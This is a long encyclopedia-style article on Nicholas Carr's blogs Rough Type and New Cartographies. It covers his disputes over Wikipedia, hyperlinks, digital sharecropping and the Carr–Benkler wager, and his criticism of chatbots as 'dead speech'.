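# Nicholas Carr's blogs Rough Type and New Cartographies

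## Two publications by one writer, 2005 to 2026

Nicholas Carr (born 1959) is an American writer on technology, business and culture. Since 2005 he has published much of his criticism on his own sites, first the blog Rough Type and, from 2024, the Substack newsletter New Cartographies. He joined the *Harvard Business Review* in 1997 after working in management consultancy, and became its executive editor. He made his name there in 2003 with the article "IT Doesn't Matter", in which he argued that information technology had become a commodity that every company could buy, so spending on it no longer gave any one of them a lasting advantage. Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer of Microsoft and Craig Barrett of Intel all replied, and some of the replies came close to denunciation, according to Rob Lucas's 2012 survey of Carr's work for New Left Review. Carr has worked as a freelance writer ever since.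 His best-known book is *The Shallows* (2010), a Pulitzer Prize finalist about how internet use affects attention and reading. *The Glass Cage* (2014) is about automation and *Superbloom* (2025) is about social media.

When Carr started blogging in the mid-2000s, the fashionable term was Web 2.0, which meant websites whose users supply the content, such as Wikipedia, blogs and social networks. By the time he moved to Substack, the excitement had shifted to large language models, programs that are trained on vast amounts of text to generate text and that run chatbots such as ChatGPT. He has been sceptical of both. He started the most argument with "The amorality of Web 2.0" (2005), a bet with the law professor Yochai Benkler, a 2014 post on AI takeover, and "Dead Labor, Dead Speech", the essay that opened New Cartographies.

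### Rough Type, 2005 to 2024

Rough Type was online by 10 May 2005, when a technology blogger mentioned finding it by chance while looking for Carr's latest article (chieftech, *Nicholas Carr on Utility Computing and RSS*, 2005). In that article, "The End of Corporate Computing", Carr predicted that companies would stop running their own computers and buy computing as they buy electricity. He continued this theme in much of his early writing on Rough Type. In a post about the software company Salesforce, for instance, he described a "third age of IT" built around the shared data centre rather than the PC.

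One of the first posts on Rough Type was a forecast about RSS, a format that lets a program collect new items from whichever sites its user picks. Carr called it the "killer protocol for push media", meaning media that deliver themselves to the reader, and he liked that the reader controlled what arrived and when. A commenter from *Wired* pointed out that the magazine had run the same story a year before. Carr was far more critical of feeds in a 2026 interview, Pullen's *The algorithm isn't going to serve you this Nicholas Carr interview*, where he blamed the social media feed for letting machines and the corporations behind them choose what people see. The two views are compatible, since an RSS user chooses the sources and a Facebook user mostly doesn't. But in the 2005 post, Carr gave no hint that feeds might take that choice away from users.

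A saved copy of the home page from 2 March 2008, with Carr's *Rumor* (2008) at the top, gives a fair idea of the blog in its busy years. It shows eight posts from eleven days, with 54 comments in total. Carr passes on a tip that Microsoft will soon build about two dozen huge data centres, argues that the company's price cuts reveal a weakness hidden by its market share, and asks Google and Microsoft to promise never to use people's medical records to target advertising. He also writes about a US Army social network for patrols in Iraq. The "Greatest hits" listed in the sidebar focus much more on culture, with titles such as "Avatars consume as much electricity as Brazilians" and "Sharecropping the long tail".

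Carr then paused the blog to write *The Shallows*, which he was finishing in 2009, and was posting again by the end of May 2010. In 2016 he published *Utopia Is Creepy*, a book made up mostly of Rough Type posts from 2005 to 2015. According to *Creepy Futures* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, it also includes tweet-length aphorisms.

Carr posted to Rough Type much less often after 2021. He had once published eight posts in eleven days, but the last seven on the home page span about two and a half years, from a tribute to the historian Leo Marx, who died in March 2022, to a farewell in 2024. The tribute was an excerpt from *The Shallows*, and another of the seven announced *Superbloom*.

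### New Cartographies, from 2024

In his farewell post on Rough Type, Carr said he was closing the blog because it had been "pretty much dormant" and had run for twenty years (nineteen, strictly), which seemed to him long enough. He hoped to blog at a faster pace on Substack, but he didn't say why he chose it over his existing site. Jim Nielsen, a blogger who builds websites and has read Carr for years, guessed in *We're All Content Creators for Machines* that Carr was starting up again partly to promote his coming book. Nielsen also wished somebody would report on why a bestselling author with a long-running WordPress blog would switch to Substack.

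The pace did pick up. By early 2026 the newsletter directory Reletter listed 44 issues of *New Cartographies*, all of them free, which works out at two or three a month. Some reprint old work, such as a "Sunday Rerun" of "I Am a Data Factory (and So Are You)", a Rough Type post from May 2018 on the metaphors people use for their dealings with tech companies. The new posts cover AI and media, including the vertical frame of phone video, cheap filler music on Spotify and Meta's decision to leave fact-checking to its users. Carr writes much less about corporate computing than he did in 2008.

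### What Carr uses a blog for

On the About page of Rough Type, Carr described the blog as a "testing ground" for ideas, some of which he might develop into articles for more formal publications. He also disclosed that technology companies had often hosted or sponsored the events where he gave paid talks, and said he did no consulting and had no other ties to those companies.

Carr used Rough Type to test his idea of computing as a utility, which he had set out in the *MIT Sloan Management Review* in spring 2005. For about two years he tried it against the news, as in the Salesforce post. In January 2008 he published the full version as *The Big Switch*, which compares the growth of central data centres with that of the electric grid. The following month he posted the opening of a new essay on the same theme, written for a business-computing site and built around the mathematician Alan Turing.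 He mentioned that Turing also appeared in his *Guardian* column that day.

A later case starts on Rough Type, where Carr published "Context Collapse and Context Restoration" in 2016. Context collapse is a media studies term for what happens when audiences that used to be separate, such as family and colleagues, all see the same post. A chapter of *Superbloom* covers the similarly named "content collapse", Carr's term for news, jokes, wars and family photographs all arriving through one device and competing on equal terms. The book's idea seems to have grown out of the post, though nine years separate them.

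Carr treats a few of his posts as finished work, including nine from Rough Type and three from New Cartographies in his list of selected articles, alongside pieces for *The Atlantic*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. None of the nine Rough Type posts dates from 2006 to 2010, when the blog was most argumentative. The list's four entries for 2026 are all magazine or web-journal essays, so New Cartographies hasn't replaced that kind of writing.

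Carr told Xconomy's *IT Matters* (2008) that nearly all the thoughts he posted were responses to something he had read. He said blogging served "a kind of a critical function" that previously had no outlet beyond a private diary, but he had mixed feelings about it because books could do things blogs couldn't. He was already quoting critics and replying to them before he started the blog, on his web page for *IT Doesn't Matter*. On the blog, he also reprinted one commenter's remarks in full as a separate post, Rough Type's *Tom Lord on ritual, knowledge and the web*. But in a passage quoted in Dempsey's *QOTD* (2005), written a few months after he started blogging, he wondered whether the blogosphere was "a fantasy of community crowded with isolated egos pretending to connect".

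### The hyperlink dispute of 2010

On 31 May 2010, in Rough Type's *Experiments in delinkification*, Carr proposed that writers try moving links out of the body of a text and listing them at the end. A few others were already trying this, including Laura Miller in her *Salon* review of *The Shallows* and a neuroethics blog at the University of British Columbia. Carr did the same in his own post.

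His reason was distraction, which he thought links caused in two ways. Readers click a link, then another, and forget what they came to read. Even when they don't click, they have to notice the link and decide against it, which uses a little attention each time. He compared links to footnotes but thought links interrupted the reader more forcefully. As evidence, he wrote that people who read hypertext (text with links) "comprehend and learn less, studies show" than people who read the same material in print, and that more links meant a larger loss. He said he didn't want to overstate the effect, and that links were one of many distractions online.

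The reaction was fierce, though Carr had only made a suggestion about layout. Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, accused him of wanting to "unbuild the web". Jeff Jarvis, a media critic, said Carr had written about links in order to get links. Carr replied that anyone with that aim would hardly publish on the morning of Memorial Day. The technology journalist Mathew Ingram suggested in the comments that Carr leave out links altogether, and then comments too. He made his case seriously that evening in *Nick Carr's Retreat From the Internet Continues* (Ingram, 2010), arguing that linking disciplines writers because it exposes their ideas to comparison with other people's. He thought leaving links out was often a sign of intellectual cowardice, and sometimes of arrogance.

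This describes the proposal unfairly, since Carr kept his links and moved them to the end of the post. Nieman Lab's *Maximizing the values of the link* (2010) made the same point and called the response disproportionate. But Ingram's argument does apply to the post's sentence about the studies. Carr's four links go to the *Salon* review, the neuroethics post, a mocking tweet and the website for his book. He doesn't link to or name any study. A commenter asked him for the references, with admitted sarcasm.

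Kevin Kelly, a founding figure at *Wired*, asked in the comments whether links could stay where they were but remain invisible until the reader moved the mouse over them. Bernstein (2010), in *Carr again*, pointed out that any decent browser could already hide links for a reader who disliked them, and doubted that anyone bothered. Carr conceded in the thread that many blog posts exist mainly to send readers elsewhere, and that it would be silly to take the links out of those.

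At first, commentators scrutinized Carr's evidence less than the etiquette of linking. CJR's *Nick Carr and How Links Hurt Reading* (2010) sided with Carr and repeated his appeal to a 2007 review of hypertext experiments. The journalist Scott Rosenberg published the first proper check of the evidence in late summer, in Salon's *Nick Carr, hypertext and delinkification* (2010). In the main study in *The Shallows*, from 2001, two Canadian researchers asked seventy people to read "The Demon Lover", a short story by Elizabeth Bowen. By Carr's account, three-quarters of those who got the version with links had trouble following it, against one in ten of the others.

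Rosenberg found that both groups had read on a screen, one paragraph at a time. One group clicked "next" to continue. The other saw three links inside each paragraph, which seemed to lead to different places but all led to the same next paragraph, and without a back button, readers couldn't find this out. The experiment shows that pointless choices in the middle of a story confuse people, but it didn't test print or anything much like a web page. Carr had also cited a review of about forty experiments. Rosenberg reported that these, too, compared text that had "next" links with text broken into branching pieces that people could read in many orders. None of the studies had tested an ordinary article with an occasional link to a source.

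This is a good rebuttal of Carr's sentence. The studies didn't compare hypertext with print, so they couldn't show that print readers learn more. Whether ordinary links slightly distract the reader is a separate question, and Rosenberg had no experiment on that either. He relied on his own habit of passing over most links and opening a few in new tabs for later. He also agreed with Carr that reading on the web was often an assault of distractions, but he blamed publishers who chopped articles into slideshows and added irrelevant links to raise their traffic. Carr had made a similar point in *The Atlantic* in 2008, when he wrote that internet companies had an economic interest in distracting people.

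Other bloggers approved of Rosenberg's check. Farrell (2010), in *Linkrot*, thought it was a good attempt. Earning My Turns' *Rosenberg on Carr on links* (2010) called Rosenberg too polite, because the blogger saw Carr's delinking campaign as the latest episode in a profitable career as "Web-critic-on-call".

### How other writers have placed him

The suspicion that Carr courts attention was familiar by then, and not only among his enemies. John Battelle, who wrote a well-known blog about the search business, responded to "Is Google Making Us Stupid?", the *Atlantic* essay that grew into *The Shallows*. In *Google*, Battelle (2008) said that Carr had a knack for baiting his hook with "contrarian link chum", and that he respected Carr's skill at it. His real complaint was about Carr's method. Carr had started from a feeling that his attention was weakening, and Battelle answered with his own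 feeling that hours of jumping between links made him smarter. Carr has never accepted that this sort of evidence is second-rate. Asked in 2026 which rule of journalism he hated, he told Pullen that it was the preference for surveys and experiments over anecdotes, since anecdotes are people's experiences. The position is defensible, but it is hard to reconcile with appeals to what "studies show".

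*Rough Type*, a 2008 review in The Irish Times, was kinder. Many prominent bloggers were moving to Twitter or posting with little enthusiasm, but the reviewer thought Carr's voice had stayed fresh after almost three years, partly because he was a professional writer and preferred large questions to the day's gossip.

The most thorough assessment is Lucas's in New Left Review. Lucas thought Carr stood out among the many technology sceptics for his clarity and historical range, and found his account of the computing business far more realistic than the usual boosterism. He had two main objections. In the business books, Carr used "infrastructure" for both cheap standard goods, such as PCs, and inherently shared networks, such as railways, without properly distinguishing them. In *The Shallows*, Carr reasoned from what Lucas called the "standpoint of the user-interface designer", considering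 little beyond one person and one device. Insecure work, long hours and the loss of a quiet home also make it hard to sit with a book, and a critic who leaves them out will tend to propose technical fixes.

Lucas's example of such a fix was the e-reader, but delinkification fits even better because it proposes a change in page layout as a remedy for declining concentration. Lucas was less careful with the evidence than Rosenberg. He repeated the claim that studies had shown hypertext to be worse than the printed page, two years after Rosenberg had found that almost none of those studies involved print.

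More recent readers tend to treat Carr as a survivor. A review of *Superbloom* in Mind Matters' *The Last Humanist* (2025) called him "perhaps the last critic standing". Nielsen, the web builder who had wondered about the move to Substack, has written eighteen notes on posts from New Cartographies, partly to criticize his own trade. In response to Carr's remark that people make machines before becoming their victims, Nielsen suggested that web developers who complain about the state of the web should look at their own part in it.

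## The Web 2.0 disputes: amateurs, unpaid work and a bet

Carr started Rough Type's first big argument when the blog was about five months old. In *The amorality of Web 2.0*, he objected to the religious tone in which writers were describing the web. According to The Signpost (2005), Wikipedia's community newspaper, he posted the essay on 3 October 2005, prompted by press coverage ahead of a Web 2.0 conference.

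His main target was "We Are the Web", an essay in that August's *Wired* by Kevin Kelly, who later joined the hyperlink dispute. Kelly predicted that the internet, the devices attached to it and billions of human minds would merge into one "Machine", and that people three thousand years from now would rank its birth with the age of Confucius and Zoroaster. Carr called this "the language of rapture". He didn't mind people seeking transcendence, but he thought those who sought it on the web could no longer judge the web. He thought they would assume that participation and amateurism were good, and never ask whether the practical effects on culture might be bad.

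### Wikipedia and "The amorality of Web 2.0"

Carr used Wikipedia, then nearly five years old, as his test case. He quoted a passage from its biography of Bill Gates that runs through a wedding, three children's birthdays, a Leonardo manuscript, an extortion plot and a cream pie in the face. He also quoted a similarly jumbled passage about Jane Fonda. He called the first "garbage" and the second "worse than bad". He regularly used Wikipedia for a quick summary, but he wouldn't recommend it to a student writing a research paper.

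Quality mattered to Carr because of the economics. Amateurs wrote Wikipedia, so it was free, and he wrote that "free trumps quality all the time". People who wrote encyclopedias for a living would "wither and die", and so would newspapers and magazines that had to compete with blogs. Carr granted that the press had many of the same faults as blogs, but a newspaper could pay for editors, proofreaders and months of reporting, and a lone blogger couldn't. He thought the recent newspaper layoffs might be just the beginning.

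Kelly replied in the comments that he agreed with most of this, except the idea that technology is morally neutral. He had reluctantly concluded that it was a force for good, and said he would need a book to argue it. Other commenters challenged Carr's examples, and one asked whether he would reach the same verdict on Wikipedia's featured articles, which its editors single out for quality. Carr answered that he had picked Gates and Fonda at random and used the first two entries he opened. He also said he wanted subjects most people would know, so the choice wasn't quite random. He argued that an encyclopedia "is best judged by its weakest entries rather than its best", because an unreliable reference work isn't worth much.

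That is a sensible standard for a reader who has to trust whatever page comes up, but it works badly for comparing encyclopedias of very different sizes. If a volunteer adds three poor paragraphs on a subject that Britannica leaves out, Wikipedia's weakest entries get weaker, even though anyone who looks up that subject is probably better off.

David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator, suggested sampling the site with its "Random page" link. He expected this to turn up mostly sketchy stubs, and rated Wikipedia as a whole "of mediocre quality with some really good bits". He agreed with Carr about the economics and thought Britannica was brilliant but doomed, so anyone who wanted a good encyclopedia in ten years had better help improve Wikipedia. Carr republished this as a separate post. The Institute for the Future of the Book's *nicholas carr on "the amorality of web 2.0"* rated it above the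 original essay. In the comments on the Institute's piece, Bob Stein pointed out that the Fonda passage came from a section on her early years, and pasted in Britannica's entire two-paragraph entry on her. Britannica's version is much better organised, but a reader would learn little about Fonda's life from it.

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, agreed with Carr about both entries, calling them "nearly unreadable crap" and asking what Wikipedia could do about it. *Wikipedia founder admits to serious quality problems* (2005), in The Register, reported his comments with some glee. The Register's favourite example was the entry on the soul singer Baby Washington, which after seven edits consisted largely of a complaint about inaccurate information. Maisonneuve (2005) described Carr's essay as the catalyst for a wider turn against Wikipedia in the press.

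### Nature's comparison with Britannica

Wales's admission didn't establish how typical the two entries were. In December 2005 Nature published the first comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica based on expert review. Its reporters sent out 50 pairs of science entries without telling the reviewers which encyclopedia each entry came from, and got 42 usable reviews back. The reviewers found 162 errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry against three. Four of the errors in each encyclopedia were serious. The worst entry was Wikipedia's on Dmitry Mendeleev, one of the creators of the periodic table, which had 19 errors, compared with 8 in Britannica's.

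Wikipedia's defenders soon cited Nature's study as proof that Wikipedia matched Britannica. In *Nature's Flawed Study of Wikipedia's Quality*, Carr wrote that the article's author had confirmed to him that it was journalism and hadn't been peer-reviewed. He objected that Nature had tested only science, which he considered Wikipedia's strongest area, and that the reporters had thrown out complaints about bad phrasing unless it seriously hindered understanding and had counted all inaccuracies equally. He thought the study showed at most that Wikipedia had about 32% more errors than Britannica on science topics, ignoring the quality of the writing.

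Carr's point about the writing is the strongest of these. He had complained about incoherent prose as much as about factual errors, and several of Nature's reviewers called the Wikipedia entries they read confusing and poorly structured. The complaint about weighting all errors equally is weaker, because Nature had reported serious errors separately and found four in each encyclopedia, though that count is too small to show much.

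Britannica waited until March 2006 to demand a retraction. According to its *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Nature had sent one reviewer only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and had sent another passages from two articles joined by text that Nature's staff had apparently written. Some entries came from a yearbook or a children's edition. Nature hadn't checked the reviewers' claims, so it marked Britannica down for spelling an Italian town "Crotone", which is correct.

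Nature (2006) refused to retract. It replied that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias and that the reviewers didn't know the source, so their mistakes should have affected both equally. This is a good answer to the charge of unchecked claims, but it doesn't fully deal with the lipids case, since a reviewer can report an omission that the rest of the article would have filled. Nature also noted that Britannica had disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points. If Britannica was right about every point it disputed, its total would drop from 123 to somewhere above 60. Wikipedia would then look considerably worse by comparison, but Britannica would still have more than one error per entry.

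News outlets often reported the result without saying that it covered only science, and Kolbe, writing on a site critical of Wikipedia, complained that they were still doing so. Carr could be careless with comparisons too. He later wrote that Wikipedia's entry on the Flintstones was twice as long as its entry on Homer. Technology Liberation Front (2007) counted 5,672 words for the Flintstones and 3,822 for Homer, which makes the Flintstones entry about 50% longer. It also noted that Homer had several related entries, including one of 1,577 words on the Homeric Question.

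Nature's figures describe Wikipedia at the end of 2005, so they can't show how good it is in 2026. Volunteers began correcting the listed errors almost at once. One of them, who had a degree in chemical engineering, told Carr's readers about doing roughly half the work in January 2006.

Carr's economic forecast about encyclopedias has held up better than his sample of two entries. He began tracking Google's results for ten historical topics in 2006, and by January 2009 Wikipedia ranked first for all ten, as U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2009) reported. Carr was by then on Britannica's board of editorial advisors. Britannica stopped printing its encyclopedia in 2012.

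He was also right that the newspaper layoffs would continue, but his explanation, that unpaid bloggers would outcompete reporters, looks weaker. The journalist Gabe Bullard's *Seven Takeaways on Convenience and News* (2026) presents a new book, *Against Convenience*, which connects the decline of original reporting and local news with platforms, analytics and changing media habits. Those causes have little to do with unpaid bloggers. Carr himself wrote in 2012 that paid corporate teams ran most of the popular blogs and that amateurs had been pushed to the margins. So the "hegemony of the amateur", which he had called the most frightening thing he could imagine, hadn't arrived. Free material did beat paid material in classified advertising, where Craigslist took income from newspapers without replacing any of their journalism.

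### Digital sharecropping

By late 2006 Carr was writing less about the quality of amateur work and more about who earned money from it. He posted "Sharecropping the Long Tail" on 19 December 2006 and later reran it as *Digital sharecropping (rerelease)* (Carr, 2006). The post cited traffic figures compiled by the technology blogger Richard MacManus. The ten largest sites had 40% of all page views in November 2006, up from 31% five years earlier, even though the number of web domains had grown from 2.9 million to 5.1 million.

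This seemed to contradict the "long tail", the theory that the web spreads attention over a vast number of small producers. Carr thought both could be true. MySpace and Facebook together had 17% of page views, but people were viewing millions of profiles made by the sites' members. If each profile counted as a separate site, the increase in concentration would disappear. He argued that the content was as scattered as ever, but its economic value had become concentrated. The platforms gave away the tools and kept ownership of the product, much as a landowner lets others work the land for a share of the crop. Carr said the sharecroppers were "generally happy", because they wanted to express themselves or socialise, and no single contribution was worth much anyway.

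Carr's evidence does not fully support his argument. Page views measure attention, and he gave no figures for what the platforms earned or spent on running the service.

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, addressed this gap in *Sharecropping 2.0?*, a post on Princeton CITP's Freedom to Tinker blog. He compared MySpace to a cheap web host. Most people who want a website pay a company to store and serve their pages, and MySpace offered a simpler version for free. Carr had assumed that the company captured most of the value. Felten asked whether its profit might be small compared with what users got from the site, and pointed out that users, judging by their behaviour, seemed to like the deal.

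Several of Felten's readers disliked that last step. One replied that the same reasoning would clear casinos and lotteries. Another described Startpagina, a Dutch site where volunteers had built pages of links since 1998. Its owner had repeatedly said he wouldn't sell it, but about two years later he sold it to a publisher for roughly €13 million. As the commenter remembered it, some 2,000 volunteers got €450 each, a total of €900,000 or about 7% of the price, and they were furious.

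Startpagina is not a typical case, since MySpace's owners had made no such promise. But it shows that current use is poor evidence that people accept the terms, because the volunteers had been content while they believed nobody was profiting. Felten's question about the overall split is still the right one, but neither he nor Carr had the numbers to answer it.

Carr returned to the subject in New Cartographies in January 2026, this time describing users as having a smaller part in making the product. In the passage quoted by Nielsen (2026), in *The "User-Generated Content" Ruse*, he wrote that platforms had spent billions designing their feeds and that it was now "absurd" to say they merely transmitted what users posted. Companies often subsidise and shape the posts themselves. According to Carr, what someone sees on Instagram is a media production that Instagram makes "for an audience of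 one: you". He had already called users' contributions "cheap inputs for the cash economy" in 2006, so the newer argument mostly adds that the platform turns those inputs into something else. He still thinks the inputs are cheap, and remarked that "the community doesn't send invoices" when Meta handed fact-checking to its users.

Section 230 is the US law that protects online services from liability for material their users post. Carr argued that it doesn't protect social media companies, because they produce content and are responsible for their programming, and that courts should decide whether they have harmed anyone. Robin Sloan quoted Carr in *The feed is the content* (Sloan, 2026) and agreed, contrasting the big platforms with services such as domain registrars, which don't promote anything.

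Carr's argument is hardest to apply to services that fall between a registrar and Instagram. A small forum that puts popular posts at the top also arranges other people's words, and Carr's argument leaves unclear how much arranging turns a host into a publisher. Mike Masnick of Techdirt raised a similar concern after two verdicts against Meta in 2026. In remarks quoted in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, he warned that the legal theories behind the verdicts wouldn't be used only against companies people dislike, and that small platforms were at risk too.

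### The Carr–Benkler wager

Carr and Yochai Benkler bet on whether paid or unpaid work would dominate the web, though both expected the two to coexist. Benkler had introduced the term peer production in 2001 for work that many people do together without wages or managers, and in *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) he argued that it was changing the economy. That summer the entrepreneur Jason Calacanis tried to hire away the top contributors to Digg, a site whose users found and ranked news stories. "Which is mightier," Carr asked, "Benkler's dream or Calacanis's wallet?" He suggested that contributors had worked for free only because no market for their work existed yet. Once buyers could identify the talented contributors, they would pay them, and social media might turn into professional media.

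Benkler answered on Carr's blog that money would change the work, because paying a few contributors makes everyone else feel like "suckers". He proposed a test, which he later quoted in full in *Carr-Benkler wager revisited*. One to three judges would survey the web on 1 August 2008, find the most influential sites in some major category, and decide whether these were "peer production processes" or "price-incentivized systems". His two sample categories were finding and filtering material, as on Digg, and images, as on Flickr. He predicted that the major systems would be mainly peer-based.

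The two men later moved the date to 1 August 2011 but never appointed the judges. In *Pay up, Yochai Benkler* (2012), Carr claimed victory and put the sum owed to him at $0.00. His evidence was that companies now produced the most popular blogs and videos, that professionals made most of the music people got online, and that software firms employed many of the contributors to large open-source projects. In the comments, he conceded encyclopedias and classified ads to Benkler.

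Benkler replied within days that he had won, and that it wasn't close. Digg had declined, but it had lost to Reddit, another site that ran on its users' contributions. He then went through the 20 most visited sites in the United States. He counted ten for himself: Facebook, YouTube, Wikipedia, Twitter, Craigslist, LinkedIn, Blogspot, Pinterest, Tumblr and t.co (Twitter's link shortener). He gave Carr Amazon, eBay and ESPN. He counted the other seven for neither side, mostly because they were search engines or portals.

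The score depends almost entirely on the rule for classifying the sites. In *Pay up, Yochai Benkler*, Carr explained "price-based players" as "commercial entities". If ownership decides, only Wikipedia of Benkler's ten sites still counts for him, because a non-profit foundation runs it and companies own the rest. Craigslist is a company too, but Carr had conceded classified ads. Carr also argued that professionals made the most popular material on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Moving those three sites and Twitter's t.co to his side would give him a seven-to-six win.

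| Rule for the same 20 sites | Benkler | Carr | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the content (Benkler's scoring) | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Who owns the site | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Who owns the site, with Craigslist conceded | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Benkler's scoring, with YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and t.co moved to Carr | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The two men can't have been betting on ownership in 2006, because Benkler's own examples of peer production, Digg and Flickr, were both commercial sites. If ownership had decided the bet, he would have been losing on the day he proposed it. Carr came close to admitting this in his comments, where he wrote that a company's size didn't matter, only whether it paid its production staff.

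In his next reply, *Social production guru, heal thyself*, Carr used a fairer test, which was to count whose work people look at. He first complained that Benkler's blog hadn't published his comment after five days, then classified 26 kinds of online activity by how their content was produced. He assigned 21 to paid production and four to peer production, and called one unclear. But the list gives greeting cards and weather forecasts the same weight as encyclopedias, and it omits social networking, the main business of the second most visited site in the country.

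His evidence on YouTube was good, since professionals had made nine of its ten most viewed videos. *The rhetoric and reality of user generated content* (Carrigan, 2017) reports a 2005 email in which one of YouTube's founders doubted that personal videos would bring in much traffic. The email supports Carr on what draws an audience, but it also makes his picture of YouTube in 2006 as an amateur playground less convincing. His evidence on Facebook was weaker. He listed the 20 most popular pages, among them Lady Gaga, Starbucks and *South Park*, but pages were for brands and public figures, so the list could not include ordinary members, whose posts were the reason most people visited.

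Outsiders also disagreed about who won. *The Carr-Benkler wager and the peer-powered economy* (2012) called Benkler the clear winner because users, very few of them salaried, produced most of the value on Facebook and Twitter. One of Carr's commenters thought Benkler must have lost, since he had proposed the bet and hadn't clearly won it. Benkler has the better case under the bet's 2006 wording. Carr was right that the web had become more commercial, but Benkler hadn't bet against that.

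Benkler's view of paying contributors looks less convincing now. He had written that mixing paid and unpaid contributors was possible but "just hard", and he expected payment to damage the community. By 2026, as Carr observed in his post on feeds, platforms were often subsidising some of the people who posted on them, while the rest kept posting for free.

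## Chatbots, writing and learning

Carr's old complaint about digital sharecropping also applies to language models, since companies train them on much of the same unpaid writing. But his first essay on machine-made text was mostly admiring. He posted it in 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out.

### From "The Automatic Muse" to "Dead Labor, Dead Speech"

In Rough Type's *The automatic muse*, Carr compared GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, to Georgie Hyde-Lees, a psychic who married the poet W. B. Yeats in 1917. Hyde-Lees produced automatic writing that supposedly came from spirits. The couple held more than 400 seances, and Yeats took images from her writing for many of his late poems. Carr thought GPT-3 worked in a similar way because it makes new text out of old human words. He wrote that its users are "in a way, communing with the dead", and that they still have to interpret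 what comes back.

His best example was "Ghosts", a story by Vauhini Vara in *The Believer*. Vara's older sister got cancer in high school and died a few years later, and Vara, though an accomplished writer, had never been able to write about the loss. She gave GPT-3 some sentences about the illness and had it continue them, and the story follows eight of these sessions. Carr called it one of the most remarkable things he had read that year, and he expected such programs to become tools for making art.

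By 2023 Carr was writing about existing text as property. Elon Musk had just turned Twitter into X, and the private-equity firm KKR was buying the publisher Simon & Schuster. On Rough Type, Carr called both deals asset plays and noted that Musk now had a large store of content for training the language model he was building. In 2024 Carr mocked an Apple feature that rewrites people's messages. A reporter had tried its "Professional" style on a note to her mother, and "I'll be home tomorrow" became "I anticipate returning home tomorrow." A Methodist bishop had also told Carr about a colleague who used AI to help write sermons. Carr expected people to start using it for condolence messages and wedding vows, and described the result as ventriloquism in reverse, with the dummy speaking through the person's mouth.

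His next post, the farewell to Rough Type, directed readers to "Dead Labor, Dead Speech". The essay starts from Karl Marx's account of capital. Marx described a factory's machines as the stored, or dead, labour of the workers who made them, in contrast to the living labour of the people who now run them. He wrote that capital feeds on living labour like a vampire. Carr applies this account to language models. People's writing, art, photography and music are "living speech", which a model uses as raw material to produce dead speech in the form of more writing, pictures and music. Social platforms had already turned people's speech into content for other people, while models, in a phrase that Nielsen quotes, use it "as content for machine consumption".

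Carr adds that without human words the models "would cease to function". Models do need human writing for training, but a finished model would go on producing text if everybody stopped writing. In that respect it is more like Marx's machine, which keeps running after its builders have died, than his vampire, which has to keep feeding.

In the essay, Carr also claims that people who let a language model speak for them pick up its taste for "naked information". He calls the model's mind "pornographic", meaning that it can only deal with what someone can state outright. He wrote that models excel at summary and mimicry, which is now a poor description of what they can do. But his worry about users doesn't depend on models being weak, because a more capable model would give people more reasons to let it speak for them.

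### Whether readers will accept it

In a passage that the literary scholar Alan Jacobs highlighted on his microblog, ayjay, Carr conceded that chatbots will probably never reproduce some qualities of human speech. He asked what those qualities are and whether people value them enough for them to survive competition from something that saves labour, and wrote that "we may discover that dead speech is sufficient for our purposes."

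He saw an early test in Spotify's use of cheap filler music. In the excerpts that Nielsen collected, Carr wrote that the tracks "stream by unnoticed" because they sound like genres the listener already knows, and that the experiment was really testing human taste. But the test was easy to pass, because someone who puts on a playlist called Lazy Sunday Morning is barely listening. That person's indifference is weak evidence of how someone who has chosen a novel would respond.

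In 2026 Carr returned to the idea in "Dead Speech", a series on New Cartographies. One of its posts is about the suspicion that now falls on all writers. Readers had some grounds for it. A Washington Post article from June 2026, excerpted by Currier (2026), mentions three cases from the previous few months. Journalists found made-up quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on knowledge, and the author had apparently pasted them in from a language model. A prizewinning story in the magazine *Granta* looked as if a bot had written it. The publisher Hachette cancelled the US edition of a novel, *Shy Girl*, over similar allegations.

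These cases suggest that people who care about books don't yet accept AI writing as a substitute, at least once they suspect it. Honest writers also have reason to worry, because the *Granta* and *Shy Girl* cases rested on how the text looked, and a writer who has used no AI can't easily prove it.

Carr thinks the separation of words from speakers began before AI and has not been all bad. In another post, "The Erasive Age", he wrote that people want the speech of distant people to reach them through letters, broadcasts and museums, and that taking this away would remove "pretty much the entirety of modernity". He objects to going further and using AI to form the words and thoughts as well.

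### The three steps in "The Mechanization of Meaning"

Carr set out the history behind this in "The Mechanization of Meaning", which Nielsen summarises. Carr divides communication through media into three jobs: creating messages, selecting which ones reach an audience, and transmitting them. Machines took over transmission first, through the telegraph, the telephone network and broadcasting. Human editors handled selection until about 2006, when Facebook introduced its News Feed and software began choosing what each member saw. With ChatGPT, machines began creating messages too. Carr worries that software with no sense of meaning now makes decisions about meaning, and that society had shown it couldn't handle automated selection before automated creation arrived.

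The dates make the changes look more sudden than they were. Google was already using software to rank web pages in the late 1990s. In his post about Apple's rewriting feature, Carr traced the third step, in which machines took over creation, back to autocorrect and autocomplete.

The steps also affect each other. In a post on creative work, Carr called the YouTube star MrBeast a "machine-listener", someone who pays attention to the machine and does what it tells him. If that is right, automated selection was influencing what people made well before software could make it for them.

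### "The Myth of Automated Learning"

Carr's most testable argument about chatbots concerns students. He opened "The Myth of Automated Learning" (2025) with surveys from a year earlier, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The Myth of Automated Learning*, which found that nearly 90% of college students and more than half of high-school students were regularly using chatbots for schoolwork. "Regularly" may overstate how often, since n+1's *Large Language Muddle* (2025) puts the share of undergraduates who use AI at least once a week at 42%. But students matter a great deal to the chatbot business. Shirky (2025), in *Is AI Enhancing Education or Replacing It?*, recalled that the summer break stalled the rapid growth in ChatGPT's users from late spring 2023 until September.

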